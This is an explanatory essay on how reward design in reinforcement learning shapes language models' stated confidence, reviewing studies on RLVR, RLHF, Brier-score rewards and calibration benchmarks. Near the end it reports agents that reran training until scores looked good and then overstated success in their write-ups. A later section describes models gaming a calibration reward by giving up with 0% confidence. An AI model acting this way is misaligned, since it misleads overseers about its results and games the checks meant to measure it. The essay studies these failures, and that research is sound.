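Practice seems to improve regular players' estimates of how likely their cards are to win more than it improves their other judgments. The chance that two given cards win against five opponents doesn't change from year to year, and a player can work it out away from the table. The professionals in Newall and Talberg's study judge a decision by its expected value, not by whether it happened to win. If they learned to do this by calculating, their skill is evidence for the value of study but little evidence of what players learn from wins and losses alone.

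Most players' expectations about their own results, by contrast, stay too high even when the feedback is as clear as a chess rating. Competition doesn't remove these players either. Entering the Sintra open cost 3 or 6 euros, which an overconfident player can afford to keep losing for decades. The best chess players and Keren's bridge experts are exceptions. They may have become calibrated as they improved, or they may have become experts partly because they already judged themselves and their chances accurately. These studies can't show which, because they compare strong players with weak ones instead of following players from their first tournaments on.

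## What rewarding correct answers does to a model's confidence

Developers usually train language models on mathematics and programming by letting them attempt problems whose answers a program can check. The reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. With $y$ for the model's answer and $y^*$ for the correct one, *RL-ARC* (2026) writes this as

$$R(y, y^*) = \mathbf{1}_{y = y^*}.$$

Rewarding a model for correct answers is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR. The model gets far more feedback than a chess player does in a lifetime, and the feedback is just as clear. But the reward doesn't depend on how confident the model was.

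### Why the best policy always gives the likeliest answer

Suppose a question has three possible answers, A, B and C, and as far as the model can tell, their chances of being right are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The question may well have one fixed answer, in which case these chances mean that among questions that look like this one to the model, A is right in 50%, B in 30% and C in 20%.

If the model gives answer $i$ with probability $\pi_i$, and that answer is right with chance $c_i$, the expected reward is

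$$J = \sum_i \pi_i c_i.$$

This is a weighted average of the chances, so it can't exceed the largest of them. It reaches 0.5 only if the model always answers A.

| Chance of giving A, B, C | Expected reward | Expected log loss |
|---|---|---|
| 33%, 33%, 33% | 0.33 | 1.10 |
| 50%, 30%, 20% | 0.38 | 1.03 |
| 80%, 15%, 5% | 0.46 | 1.28 |
| 100%, 0%, 0% | 0.50 | infinite |

The last column shows why models tend to be better calibrated before this kind of training. Developers first train a language model to predict the next word of existing text and score it by log loss. This is a proper scoring rule, so the model does best if its probabilities match the true probabilities. By contrast, if an answer is right half the time, the correctness-only reward is highest when the model gives that answer a probability of 100%.

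Training moves toward that policy step by step. Suppose the model turns an adjustable score for each answer into probabilities in the standard way. Under the simple update rule for reinforcement learning, the average change in the score of answer $i$ is then proportional to

$$\pi_i\,(c_i - J).$$

Training reinforces an answer if it is right more often than the model's current average. If answers A, B and C are right 50%, 30% and 20% of the time, and the model starts by giving them at those same rates, its average is 0.38. The changes are then +0.060 for A, −0.024 for B and −0.036 for C. Once the model gives A 90% of the time, B 7% and C 3%, the change for A has shrunk to +0.021, but it never becomes negative.

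Always giving A is the right choice, just as a bettor who can only pick winners, and gets the same prize for any correct pick, should pick the favourite every time. The bettor can do this without thinking the favourite is certain to win. The probability a trained model gives an answer is partly a decision about what to do, so it no longer works as an estimate of the chance of being right. In principle, the model could still say "50%" when asked how sure it is.

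But the reward doesn't teach it to do so. Suppose that after giving an answer, the model writes "90%" in four attempts out of five and "50%" in the fifth. If the answer is right, the update raises whichever number the model happened to write. In suitable units, "90%" gains 0.2 each time the model writes it and loses 0.8 each time it writes "50%", so the average change is

$$0.8 \times 0.2 - 0.2 \times 0.8 = 0.$$

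The same holds with the signs reversed if the answer is wrong. The stated confidence can still drift by chance or change as a side effect, because the same adjustable numbers inside the model produce both the answer and the confidence. A Kelly bettor who exaggerates their confidence loses money by staking too much, but a model under this reward in effect stakes the same amount on every answer.

The reward also gives a model no reason to admit ignorance. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026), citing work by Adam Kalai and colleagues, notes that most benchmarks give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer. A guess with a 5% chance of being right therefore scores 0.05 on average, more than abstaining.

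### GPT-4 and training on human preferences

Researchers noticed the loss of calibration before RLVR became common. In 2023, OpenAI tested GPT-4 on part of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many academic subjects, and used the probability the model gave each answer letter as its confidence. Before post-training, which turns a text predictor into an assistant, these probabilities closely matched how often the choices were right, with an ECE of 0.007. After post-training, the ECE rose to 0.074. GPT-4's post-training involved several methods, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning.

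Post-training as such doesn't seem to make models miscalibrated. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) compares three versions of the open model Mistral-7B: the base model, a version further trained to imitate example responses, and a version that was also trained on preferences between responses. The first two learned by predicting text under a proper scoring rule and were better calibrated. The third learned partly through direct preference optimization (DPO), which is not a proper scoring rule, and was significantly miscalibrated.

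Training on human preferences can also favour overconfidence directly. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict which one they prefer. The language model is then trained to score highly with the reward model. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested whether reward models favour confident responses by adding random confidence scores to two copies of the same response, between 7 and 10 out of 10 for one copy and between 0 and 3 for the other. The reward models consistently scored the more confident copy higher, even if the response was one that people had rejected. Training on such scores encourages a model to state high confidence whatever it knows, whereas a reward based only on correctness doesn't depend on stated confidence.

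Leng and colleagues also asked two pairs of models how confident they were in their answers to common-sense questions. The versions from before preference training gave a wider range of scores, while the later versions mostly gave high ones.

The effect on measured calibration is less clear. The researchers write that ordinary RLHF made ECE worse, but their results for Llama 3, an open model from Meta, mostly show the opposite. Across six sets of questions, answered both directly and with written reasoning, ECE fell in nine of the twelve comparisons, and accuracy rose in all nine. On school mathematics problems with written reasoning, for example, accuracy rose from 55% to 74% and ECE fell from 0.44 to 0.26. If the model was overconfident throughout, its average stated confidence barely changed, from about 98% before the training to close to 100% afterwards, and ECE fell because accuracy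 moved closer to that confidence.

Results from retraining the reward model suggest that its bias matters. Leng and colleagues trained it to prefer high confidence on the better response and low confidence on the worse one. Language models trained with this reward model had lower expected calibration error (ECE) than those trained with ordinary RLHF in nearly every comparison.

### Qwen3-8B before and after RLVR

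In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) measured how a reward based only on correctness affects Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba. They trained it on mathematics problems for about 120 updates in its "non-thinking" mode, in which it answers without reasoning at length first.

The training method, GRPO, has the model attempt each problem several times, here eight, and compares the attempts with one another. If $m$ is the average reward of the eight attempts and $\sigma$ their standard deviation, an attempt with reward $r$ counts as

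$$A = \frac{r - m}{\sigma}.$$

If two attempts out of eight are right, each right one counts as +1.73 and each wrong one as −0.58.

The researchers then tested the model on five sets of competition problems, including the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME). They measured confidence both from the probabilities the model gave to its own words and from the number it stated. They also reported a positive calibration error (PCE), which is meant to count only the groups of answers where confidence exceeds accuracy. The averages over the five sets were:

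| | Accuracy | ECE | PCE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word probabilities, before | 49.0% | 0.311 | 0.312 | 0.796 |
| Word probabilities, after | 60.4% | 0.248 | 0.362 | 0.749 |
| Stated confidence, before | 46.4% | 0.435 | 0.426 | 0.609 |
| Stated confidence, after | 57.4% | 0.372 | 0.363 | 0.532 |

Ma and colleagues conclude that RLVR makes overconfidence worse, and they emphasize the rise in PCE from 0.312 to 0.362. On the 2024 AIME alone, PCE rose from 0.431 to 0.505. They also report that the model's average confidence rose during training from about 0.88 to above 0.98, while the variance of that confidence fell from 0.006 to about 0.001.

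These results are more mixed than the conclusion suggests. ECE fell for both kinds of confidence, and PCE fell for stated confidence. Ma and colleagues use PCE because a rise in accuracy alone can lower ECE. By their formula, PCE sums only some of the terms in ECE, so it can't be larger than ECE. But after training, they report a PCE of 0.362 and an ECE of 0.248. They may have divided by the number of answers in the overconfident groups instead of by all answers. In that case, the rise in PCE shows that the overconfident answers became more overconfident on average, but not that the model as a whole did.

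The rise in average confidence must also come from different questions or a different calculation. A model that averaged 98% confidence and was right 60% of the time would have an expected calibration error (ECE) of at least 0.38.

The fall in AUROC is better evidence of harm. AUROC fell for both kinds of confidence, and for stated confidence it ended at 0.532, barely above chance, so after training the model's stated confidence was almost no help in telling its right answers from its wrong ones. Someone can correct a model that is always 30 points too confident by subtracting 30, but no such correction helps if right and wrong answers come with the same number.

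*Calibration-Aware Policy Optimization for Reasoning LLMs* (2026) also finds that calibration deteriorates under GRPO-style training, in two smaller mathematics models. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) compares three ways of training the smaller Qwen3-4B on the same data. Reinforcement learning narrowed the gap between confidence and accuracy, but only "mechanically", by making the model more accurate. Training the model to imitate correct examples, which again uses log loss, gave an ECE of 0.034 and an AUROC of 0.879. Qwen3-4B had already been through reinforcement learning before these experiments, so the lost calibration was evidently recoverable.

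### Do accuracy and calibration conflict?

Ma and colleagues offer two proofs to explain their results. In the first, a version of the argument about answers A, B and C, they claim that the best policy under a correctness-only reward puts all its probability on a single correct solution. This is slightly too strong, because a model that divides its attempts among several correct solutions earns the same reward. A model that is certain and always right isn't overconfident, but the researchers argue that its certainty carries over to new questions that resemble the old ones and have different answers.

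The second proof concerns what happens when developers reward accuracy and calibration together. Let $R$ be 1 for a right solution and 0 for a wrong one, let $\phi$ be the confidence that goes with a solution, and let $\ell$ be a calibration loss that depends on the average confidence $c$. The gradient of an objective is the direction in which to change the model to improve it fastest. Ma and colleagues show that the overlap between the accuracy and calibration gradients is

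$$-\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial c}\,\mathrm{Cov}(R, \phi).$$

When a model is overconfident, raising its confidence increases the loss, so the first factor is negative. If correct solutions also tend to come with higher confidence, the covariance is positive. The overlap is then negative, so a step that improves one objective makes the other worse.

Suppose a model writes bold and hesitant solutions equally often. The bold ones come with 95% confidence and are right 60% of the time, and the hesitant ones come with 60% confidence and are right 40% of the time. The model's average confidence is 77.5% and its accuracy is 50%, a gap of 27.5 points. Writing only hesitant solutions would narrow the gap to 20 points but lower accuracy to 40%, while writing only bold ones would raise accuracy to 60% but widen the gap to 35 points.

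The proof leaves something out, though. It holds the accuracy target fixed while it calculates the calibration gradient, but an overconfident model can also close the gap by getting more answers right. If the loss is the squared gap between average confidence and accuracy, and the gradient includes this second effect, the overlap becomes

$$2\,(c - \mathbb{E}[R])\,\big(\mathrm{Var}(R) - \mathrm{Cov}(R,\phi)\big).$$

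In the example, the variance is 0.25 and the covariance only 0.0175, so the overlap is positive and the two goals are aligned. Training could favour the right solutions of each kind over the wrong ones. The conflict therefore comes from certain training objectives, and a more accurate model need not be worse calibrated.

Their remedy, DCPO, has the model write its confidence after its solution. It rewards the words of the solution only for correctness, and the confidence only for being close to a blend of whether that attempt was right and the share of the group's attempts that were right. This cut the ECE of stated confidence to 0.128, with accuracy at 60.8%.

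When Ma and colleagues removed the separation between the two rewards, accuracy fell to 57.3% and ECE rose to 0.258. So the two goals can interfere with each other in practice, even if the proof doesn't show that they must. How much accuracy is lost is uncertain. Adding a Brier score to the reward, as Mehul Damani and colleagues had proposed, lowered accuracy on the 2024 AIME from 40.0% to 32.8%, but that exam has only 30 questions. Over all five sets, accuracy was 56.5%, only 0.9 points lower than the 57.4% of a model that was rewarded only for correctness but also had to state its confidence.

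### Reasoning before stating a confidence

Some models trained to reason at length are better calibrated than ordinary ones, which seems to contradict these results. Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence*, compared six of these models with non-reasoning counterparts on six sets of questions. The models answered each question and then chose one of ten confidence levels, from "almost no chance" to "almost certain". The reasoning models were better calibrated in 33 of the 36 comparisons.

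Higher accuracy doesn't explain why the reasoning models are better calibrated. On a set of trivia questions, Qwen2.5-Instruct got 71.8% right with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.129, while R1-Distill-Qwen, a reasoning model built on the same base, got 72.7% right with an ECE of 0.042. Qwen2.5-Instruct gave about 85% or 95% confidence on more than four-fifths of the questions. R1-Distill-Qwen used a wider range of confidence levels, although it rarely went below 55%. On another set of factual questions, the reasoning model GLM-Z1 was less accurate than its non-reasoning counterpart (57% against 64%) but still better calibrated.

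Yoon and colleagues attribute the improvement to behaviour during reasoning, such as checking an answer or considering another one. To track confidence, they interrupted the reasoning at different points and had the model answer at once. In one example, R1-Distill-Qwen answered "Cleisthenes" every time. Its confidence rose when the reasoning included another supporting fact, fell when it considered Pericles, and rose again when it ruled him out. Across many questions, the calibration of reasoning models improved steadily as they reasoned. Removing the parts that explored alternatives or reconsidered earlier steps made calibration worse. Non-reasoning models became better calibrated when the prompt contained examples of this kind of reasoning.

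This doesn't show that a correctness-only reward teaches calibration. DeepSeek made R1-Distill-Qwen by training a Qwen model to imitate another model's written reasoning, with no reinforcement learning of its own. Yoon and colleagues found that Qwen3, which can reason first or answer directly, was much better calibrated when it reasoned first. Both modes use the same trained network, so a difference in training can't explain the gap.

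The reward may still improve calibration indirectly. It favours models that check their work, because checking produces more right answers, and a model that has checked its work has better evidence about whether it is right. Ma and colleagues trained and tested Qwen3-8B without long reasoning, so their model had little chance to benefit from this. The derivation with three answers shows only that the reward gives no credit for accurate confidence. A model's confidence could still become somewhat more accurate as it learns something else.

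### Recent frontier models

The most widely published calibration figures for leading models come from *Humanity's Last Exam*, a benchmark of 2,500 very difficult questions. Scale AI, which publishes the results, asks each model how confident it is and calculates a root-mean-square calibration error. This resembles ECE but squares the gaps between confidence and accuracy before averaging them, so large gaps count for more. The last column, added here for comparison, gives the approximate error a model with the same accuracy would have if it always claimed to be 100% sure.

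| Model (February 2026) | Accuracy | Calibration error | Error if always 100% sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 45.9% | 50 | 54 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 34.4% | 46 | 66 |
| GPT-5 Pro | 31.6% | 49 | 68 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 24.4% | 67 | 76 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 5.7% | 83 | 94 |
| Nova Pro | 4.4% | 80 | 96 |

All six models were badly overconfident on these questions. The more accurate models had smaller calibration errors, but much of the difference arose because getting more answers right narrows the gap between confidence and accuracy, even when confidence stays the same. Gemini got the most answers right, yet it was only slightly better calibrated than if it had claimed certainty on every answer. Claude Opus 4.6 was right less often but expressed more doubt.

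The exam probably exaggerates how overconfident these models are in ordinary use. Its creators discarded questions that the leading models of the time could answer, so an unusually large share of those left look easier than they are. The research organisation FutureHouse also estimated in 2025 that the official answers to around 30% of the text-only chemistry and biology questions were wrong, which the exam's own team partly confirmed. A model that confidently gives the right answer to such a question counts as overconfident.

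Newer models can even underestimate their general abilities. In *LLMs don't know who they are*, Variengien (2026) asked recent models to estimate their own score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. They guessed too low, and Claude Fable 5.2, one of the strongest models available, gave about the same estimate as the much smaller Claude Haiku 5.5. The models barely changed their estimates when they could search the web and write programs to test themselves, and most of the changes came from working out how recent their training data was. These are quick experiments by one person, but they suggest that millions of rewarded attempts at hard problems teach a model little about how capable it has become. Variengien thinks the models may rely instead on what their training texts say about older AI systems.

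Chess players err in the other direction, but they know their ratings. Each training update changes a model's behavior without giving it a running total of its rewards or any other record of how often it succeeded.

A model can also identify a result as doubtful and still present it as a success. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, October 2026) describes a test in which the research group Epoch AI asked two agents, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, to invent a new method for training language models. Each had 3,000 hours of computing time on specialised chips. Epoch AI compared their methods with a recent one by human researchers that neither agent had seen. After allowing for how much it slowed down training, Sol's method achieved 15% of the human method's improvement, and Fable's achieved none.

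Both agents implied in their write-ups that they had succeeded, but they had repeated nearly identical training runs until one happened to score well. If scores vary randomly with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs of a useless method will score about 1.5 points above the method's true average. Fable described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of the model that happened to score higher. It mentioned them only in passing in its write-up, and Sol left its own out. Both also overstated how original their methods were.

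The agents recognized in their working notes that the reruns would inflate their scores, so they hadn't simply misjudged a probability. Owen and Bye think this was probably reward hacking (getting a high score in a way the developers didn't intend), but they leave open how much was deliberate and how much was confusion. They don't trace the behaviour to any stage of training. If it was reward hacking, better private estimates wouldn't have made the write-ups more accurate, because the agents already knew enough to report their results correctly.

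## Rewards that pay for accurate confidence

A correctness-only reward pays the same whatever confidence a model states, so an obvious remedy is to let part of the reward depend on the stated confidence. Koessler and colleagues did something similar when they paid bettors for accurate probabilities. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, apply the idea to language models. The model writes an answer and then a confidence $q$ between 0 and 1. With $z = 1$ for a right answer and $z = 0$ for a wrong one, the reward is

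$$R = z - (q - z)^2.$$

The first term is the usual reward for correctness. The second subtracts the Brier score of the stated confidence.

### Why honesty and accuracy both pay

Suppose an answer has a chance $p$ of being right. A right answer earns $1-(1-q)^2$ and a wrong one earns $-q^2$, so the expected reward is

$$p\,[1-(1-q)^2] - (1-p)\,q^2 = p^2 - (q-p)^2.$$

The model loses the square of any gap between $q$ and $p$, so it does best to state $q = p$, which earns $p^2$. Because $p^2$ rises with $p$, it also does best to give the answer that is most likely to be right. In the earlier example, where answers A, B and C were right 50%, 30% and 20% of the time, a model that states $q = p$ earns 0.25 for A, 0.09 for B and 0.04 for C.

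For an answer that is right 60% of the time, the rewards are:

| Stated confidence | Reward if right | Reward if wrong | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.51 | −0.09 | 0.27 |
| 60% | 0.84 | −0.36 | 0.36 |
| 80% | 0.96 | −0.64 | 0.32 |
| 100% | 1.00 | −1.00 | 0.20 |

Training can now change the stated confidence in a consistent direction, whereas the average change under the correctness-only reward was zero. The model from the previous section writes "90%" in four attempts out of five and "50%" in the fifth. If its answer is right 60% of the time, "90%" receives an average reward of 0.27 and "50%" receives 0.35. The average over all attempts is 0.286, so the updates make "50%" more likely and "90%" less likely.

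Log loss is a proper scoring rule too, but it can't simply replace the Brier score here. The reward would then be $1 + \ln q$ for a right answer and $\ln(1-q)$ for a wrong one. An honest 60% answer would earn

$$0.6\,(1 + \ln 0.6) + 0.4 \ln 0.4 \approx -0.07.$$

A model that writes nonsense and states 0% confidence is sure to be wrong, but it gets a reward of exactly 0, which is more than it would average with answers that are right six times out of ten. The Brier score avoids this problem because an honest model's expected penalty, $p(1-p)$, is never larger than $p$, its expected gain from being right.

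Damani and colleagues confirmed the problem on a toy task. The model saw up to five draws from five options with unknown probabilities, then either predicted the next draw or answered "−1", which was never right. After training with log loss, it answered "−1" with 0% confidence nearly every time, which gave it perfect calibration and zero accuracy. After training with the Brier score instead, it was right 34% of the time and had an ECE of 0.02.

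### The HotpotQA experiment

For the main experiment, Damani and colleagues trained the base version of Qwen2.5-7B, before any post-training, on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA. Each question requires facts from two paragraphs, which come mixed with irrelevant ones. To make some questions uncertain, they removed one of the two relevant paragraphs from a third of the questions and both from another third. For each question, the model wrote its reasoning, an answer, an analysis of what might be wrong with that answer, and then its confidence.

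The researchers trained a second copy of the model on the same questions, but rewarded it only for correct answers. This copy didn't state a confidence during training. At test time, the researchers appended an unfinished sentence about its confidence to its output, and the model filled in a number from 0 to 100. They also trained a separate 7B classifier to predict from the question and the solution whether this second copy's answer was right.

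The test used 1,000 HotpotQA questions with both relevant paragraphs present, and six sets of other questions on general knowledge, common sense, science and mathematics.

| | HotpotQA accuracy | AUROC | ECE | New tasks: accuracy | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.7% | 0.54 | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.54 | 0.40 |
| Correctness-only reward | 63.0% | 0.50 | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.50 | 0.46 |
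| Correctness-only reward, confidence from classifier | 63.0% | 0.66 | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.58 | 0.24 |
| Calibration reward | 62.1% | 0.69 | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.68 | 0.21 |

On HotpotQA, the calibration reward almost eliminated the calibration error and lowered accuracy by less than one point, which is within the margin of error.

After training with the correctness-only reward, nearly all the model's stated confidences on HotpotQA were between 90% and 100%, as the researchers' histogram shows. ECE fell from 0.53 to 0.37, which looks like better calibration, but 0.37 is exactly the share of answers that were wrong, and therefore the ECE of a model whose stated confidence is always 100%. Such a model would also have a Brier score of 0.37 and an AUROC of 0.50, and these were the scores in the experiment.

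The error therefore fell only because accuracy rose. If the model was overconfident throughout before training, its average confidence was about 93%. In that case, training raised its confidence by about 7 points and its accuracy by 23, so the gap shrank by 16 points. On the new tasks, accuracy hardly changed, so the higher confidence increased the error. ECE again almost equaled the share of wrong answers on each set. It was 0.88 on SimpleQA, a set of obscure factual questions, where 87.6% of the answers were wrong, and 0.09 on the common-sense questions, where 9.2% were wrong.

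The correctness-only model still had information about which answers were doubtful, but it did not use it when stating its confidence. The probabilities it gave to the words of its answers ranked the answers fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.72 on HotpotQA, the highest of any method in the comparison. However, these probabilities were far too high on average, with an ECE of 0.36.

On a SimpleQA question about who won the Jerlov Award, an oceanography prize, in 2018, both models named the wrong person. The correctness-only model stated 100% confidence, while the model trained with the calibration reward noted that the name was not well known in the field and stated 25%. Under the calibration reward, the first answer would score −1 and the second about −0.06.

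### How much of the gain comes from the reward

The two models had different rewards, but also only one analysed its uncertainty before stating a confidence. When Damani and colleagues asked the correctness-only model to write the same kind of analysis, its ECE on HotpotQA fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. When they told the other model to skip the analysis, its ECE rose from 0.03 to 0.09. The reward therefore accounts for most of the difference, although the comparison is slightly unfair because the correctness-only model never stated a confidence during training.

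The results in mathematics were similar but less impressive. After training on 15,000 problems with numerical answers, the correctness-only model got 72.9% right on three sets of mathematics problems and had an ECE of 0.26. With the calibration reward, accuracy was 72.7% and ECE was 0.10, no better than the separate classifier's. The model's analyses of its solutions were often generic, so Damani and colleagues trained another version that first learned to imitate 500 analyses by DeepSeek-R1, a larger reasoning model whose analyses were more specific. This reduced ECE to 0.08 and raised AUROC from 0.67 to 0.78.

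That version's accuracy on new tasks was only 43.8%. It often found the right answer in its reasoning and then put an unrelated number in the space for the answer. Adding a sentence to the prompt telling it not to do this raised accuracy to 49.8%.

The benefit also varies between models. On HotpotQA, the calibration reward gave OLMo-2-7B an ECE of 0.09, compared with 0.38 for the correctness-only reward. The difference was smaller for the newer Qwen3-8B, at 0.23 compared with 0.36.

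### Giving up on hard questions

The calibration reward is close to being exploitable. If the Brier score had a weight of $k$ instead of 1, an honest model would expect to earn

$$p - k\,p(1-p) = p\,(1 - k + kp).$$

This is never negative if $k$ is at most 1. With any larger weight, it is negative for answers that are unlikely enough to be right, and the model would do better by answering nonsense with 0% confidence. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) call this confidence reward hacking in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*. They work out which rewards allow it, including those where the amount given for a right answer depends on the stated confidence.

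The table gives the expected reward for an honest attempt under four rewards. Giving up with 0% confidence earns 0 under all of them.

| Chance of being right | Correctness only | Calibration reward | Brier score with double weight | Correctness plus log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.20 | 0.04 | −0.12 | −0.30 |
| 40% | 0.40 | 0.16 | −0.08 | −0.27 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.36 | 0.12 | −0.07 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.48 | 0.30 |

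With double weight on the Brier score, an agent gets a higher expected reward by giving up whenever its chance of being right is below 50%. With log loss, the threshold is about 65%.

Tan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a smaller model, with each of these rewards. The accuracies below are for a version of HotpotQA with two paragraphs removed at random and for the hardest problems in Big-Math, a mathematics dataset.

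| Questions | Correctness only | Calibration reward | Brier score with double weight | Correctness plus log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, easy | 62.7% | 63.2% | 53.0% | 20.2% |
| HotpotQA, medium | 42.5% | 41.8% | 23.2% | 6.2% |
| HotpotQA, hard | 21.0% | 20.3% | 9.6% | 2.0% |
| Big-Math, hard | 32.3% | 31.2% | 31.9% | 27.5% |

With double weight, the model lost about a sixth of its right answers on easy HotpotQA questions and more than half on hard ones, as one would expect if it gives up when unsure. Late in training, some models answered "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. On DeepMath-103K, a harder mathematics set, correctness-only training reached between 39% and 53% accuracy. Both exploitable rewards reduced accuracy to practically zero, yet these models would have looked excellent to a developer who checked only calibration.

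On Big-Math, by contrast, double weight made almost no difference, even though the model got only about a third of the hard problems right. Perhaps the model never found the exploit during that training. Or it may solve some of these problems nearly every time and others almost never, so it would gain little from giving up. Tan and colleagues leave open when exploitation occurs.

Damani and colleagues had also tried log loss on HotpotQA and seen no exploitation; accuracy was 59.5%. Their model was larger, which may explain the difference. But their test questions came with both relevant paragraphs, so they could have missed a model that gave up only when paragraphs were missing.

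Log loss can be made safe by reducing its weight and keeping stated confidence from getting too close to 0 or 1. With a weight of about 0.19 and a minimum confidence of about 0.5%, honest effort is always the best strategy. Tan and colleagues found no sign of exploitation at this weight.

### Does the calibration reward cost accuracy?

Other researchers have found larger accuracy losses than Damani and colleagues did, even with the safe weight of 1. *RL-ARC* reports that on mathematics, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters got 59.5% right after correctness-only training and 52.1% after training with the calibration reward. The loss was about two points for Qwen2.5-7B and less than one for Qwen3-8B. *Scaling with Confidence* (2026) reports a loss for the smaller Llama-3.2-3B and interprets it as an increase in deliberately wrong answers with low confidence.

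The theorem doesn't fit that interpretation well, because a deliberately wrong answer earns 0 and an honest attempt earns $p^2$. But the reward may still weaken the incentive to learn hard material. If a model improves from a 5% to a 15% chance of solving a problem, its expected reward rises by 0.10 under the correctness-only reward but by only 0.02 under the calibration reward. For a model that rarely succeeds, random variation between attempts could easily hide such a small gain. The model would then give more wrong answers with low confidence, even if giving up never earned a higher reward.

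Rewards with the same best policy can still lead to different biases, because training usually stops before a model reaches that policy. The calibration reward penalises overconfidence and underconfidence equally. Tan and colleagues also tested a reward of $q$ for a right answer and $q + \ln(1-q)$ for a wrong one. If an answer has a 60% chance of being right, stating 60% is again best, with an expected reward of 0.233. Stating 80% lowers the expected reward by 0.077, while stating 40% lowers it by only 0.038. Across several rewards of this kind, models tended to be less overconfident when the reward penalised overconfidence more heavily. On easy problems in DeepMath-103K, however, accuracy was 33% with the asymmetric reward and 51% with the calibration reward, although neither reward makes giving up worthwhile.

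### Rewarding only the words that state the confidence

A developer can rule out deliberately wrong answers by preventing the calibration score from affecting the answer. In *Rewarding Doubt*, Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues (2025) had the model answer first, then trained only the confidence that followed. They describe the task as a betting game in which higher confidence is a larger bet. The score was a form of log loss, which also determines how fast a Kelly bettor's money grows.

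Llama-3-8B was trained on trivia questions, with confidence stated as a whole number from 0 to 10. ECE fell from 0.35 to 0.02 and AUROC rose from 0.59 to 0.86, while accuracy stayed at 63%. Log loss is harmless in this design because the model can't increase its reward by changing its answer.

Damani and colleagues tested the same approach with a Brier score. They started from their correctness-only model and applied the score only to the analysis and the confidence. Accuracy stayed at 62% and ECE fell to 0.08, but AUROC was only 0.53. Like Forecaster C in the rain example, the model was calibrated but uninformative. The researchers suggest that correctness-only training may have left the model's outputs with too little variety for it to learn from. Bani-Harouni and colleagues got a much higher AUROC, so the weakness doesn't affect every model trained this way. When Damani and colleagues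 applied the score to the whole output, with no reward for correctness, the model learned to give empty or trivial answers with 0% confidence.

Ma and colleagues' method, DCPO, also keeps the two rewards separate, but its score for confidence is the absolute gap between the confidence and a target, which is not a proper scoring rule. If the target were just whether the answer was right, a 60% answer would have an expected gap of

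$$0.6\,(1-q) + 0.4\,q = 0.6 - 0.2\,q,$$

which is smallest when the model claims 100%. DCPO avoids most of this problem because its target also includes the share of attempts that were right, which is usually close to the true chance. That share is also much less noisy than a single outcome. When the true chance is 60%, a single outcome has a standard deviation of 0.49 and the average of eight outcomes has one of 0.17.

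### Several answers with a probability for each

A model that gives only its most likely answer gives no information about the alternatives, even if its confidence is accurate. In *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to give three different answers with a confidence for each. For one patient, it listed tuberculosis at 40% and pneumonia and bronchitis at 30% each. The reward was the number of correct answers minus the average Brier score of the three confidences.

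On a set of medical cases where several diagnoses can be correct, the model that listed three answers had an ECE of 0.01 on its first answer. A model that gave one diagnosis under the ordinary calibration reward did about as well, at 0.02, while the correctness-only model had an ECE of 0.34. The three-answer lists included more of the correct diagnoses than three separate answers from the single-answer model, but the first answer on the list was right less often, in 43% of cases compared with 55%.

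On HotpotQA questions with missing paragraphs, the multi-answer model was worse calibrated than the single-answer one, with an ECE of 0.31 for its first answer compared with 0.13. Its three confidences tended to add up to 100%, although the three answers included a correct one less than 30% of the time. Stating lower confidences would have raised its expected reward, but a proper scoring rule can only reinforce confidences that the model tries. Puri and colleagues attribute the failure to a strong habit from earlier training, which the model didn't depart from enough during reinforcement learning to break.

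### Confidence on new kinds of question

The average ECE of 0.21 on new tasks in the HotpotQA experiment hides errors in opposite directions. For the model trained with the calibration reward, the results on the six sets were:

| Questions | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA (obscure facts) | 12.1% | 0.34 | 0.60 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 41.5% | 0.16 | 0.55 |
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 45.4% | 0.19 | 0.72 |
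| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 60.8% | 0.06 | 0.73 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 86.3% | 0.20 | 0.74 |
| CommonsenseQA (common sense) | 91.3% | 0.30 | 0.73 |

The model must have been underconfident on CommonsenseQA, because a model that is right 91% of the time can't be overconfident by 30 points. It was mostly overconfident on SimpleQA. If the errors on each set were all in one direction, its average confidence was about 61% on CommonsenseQA and 46% on SimpleQA, a difference of only 15 points, even though its accuracy differed by 79 points.

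The model seems to have learned roughly how often it was right on HotpotQA and to have adjusted too little when the difficulty changed. Within most of the sets, its confidence was still generally higher on right answers than on wrong ones. The correctness-only model had a much lower ECE on CommonsenseQA, but only because constant near-certainty looks calibrated when the questions are easy.

Bani-Harouni and colleagues found a similar limit. After training, their model had an ECE of 0.02 on trivia. Training reduced its ECE on medical exam questions from 0.45 to 0.11, but did not improve it on common-sense questions, where it was 0.28 before training and 0.29 after. AUROC improved on both the medical and common-sense questions.

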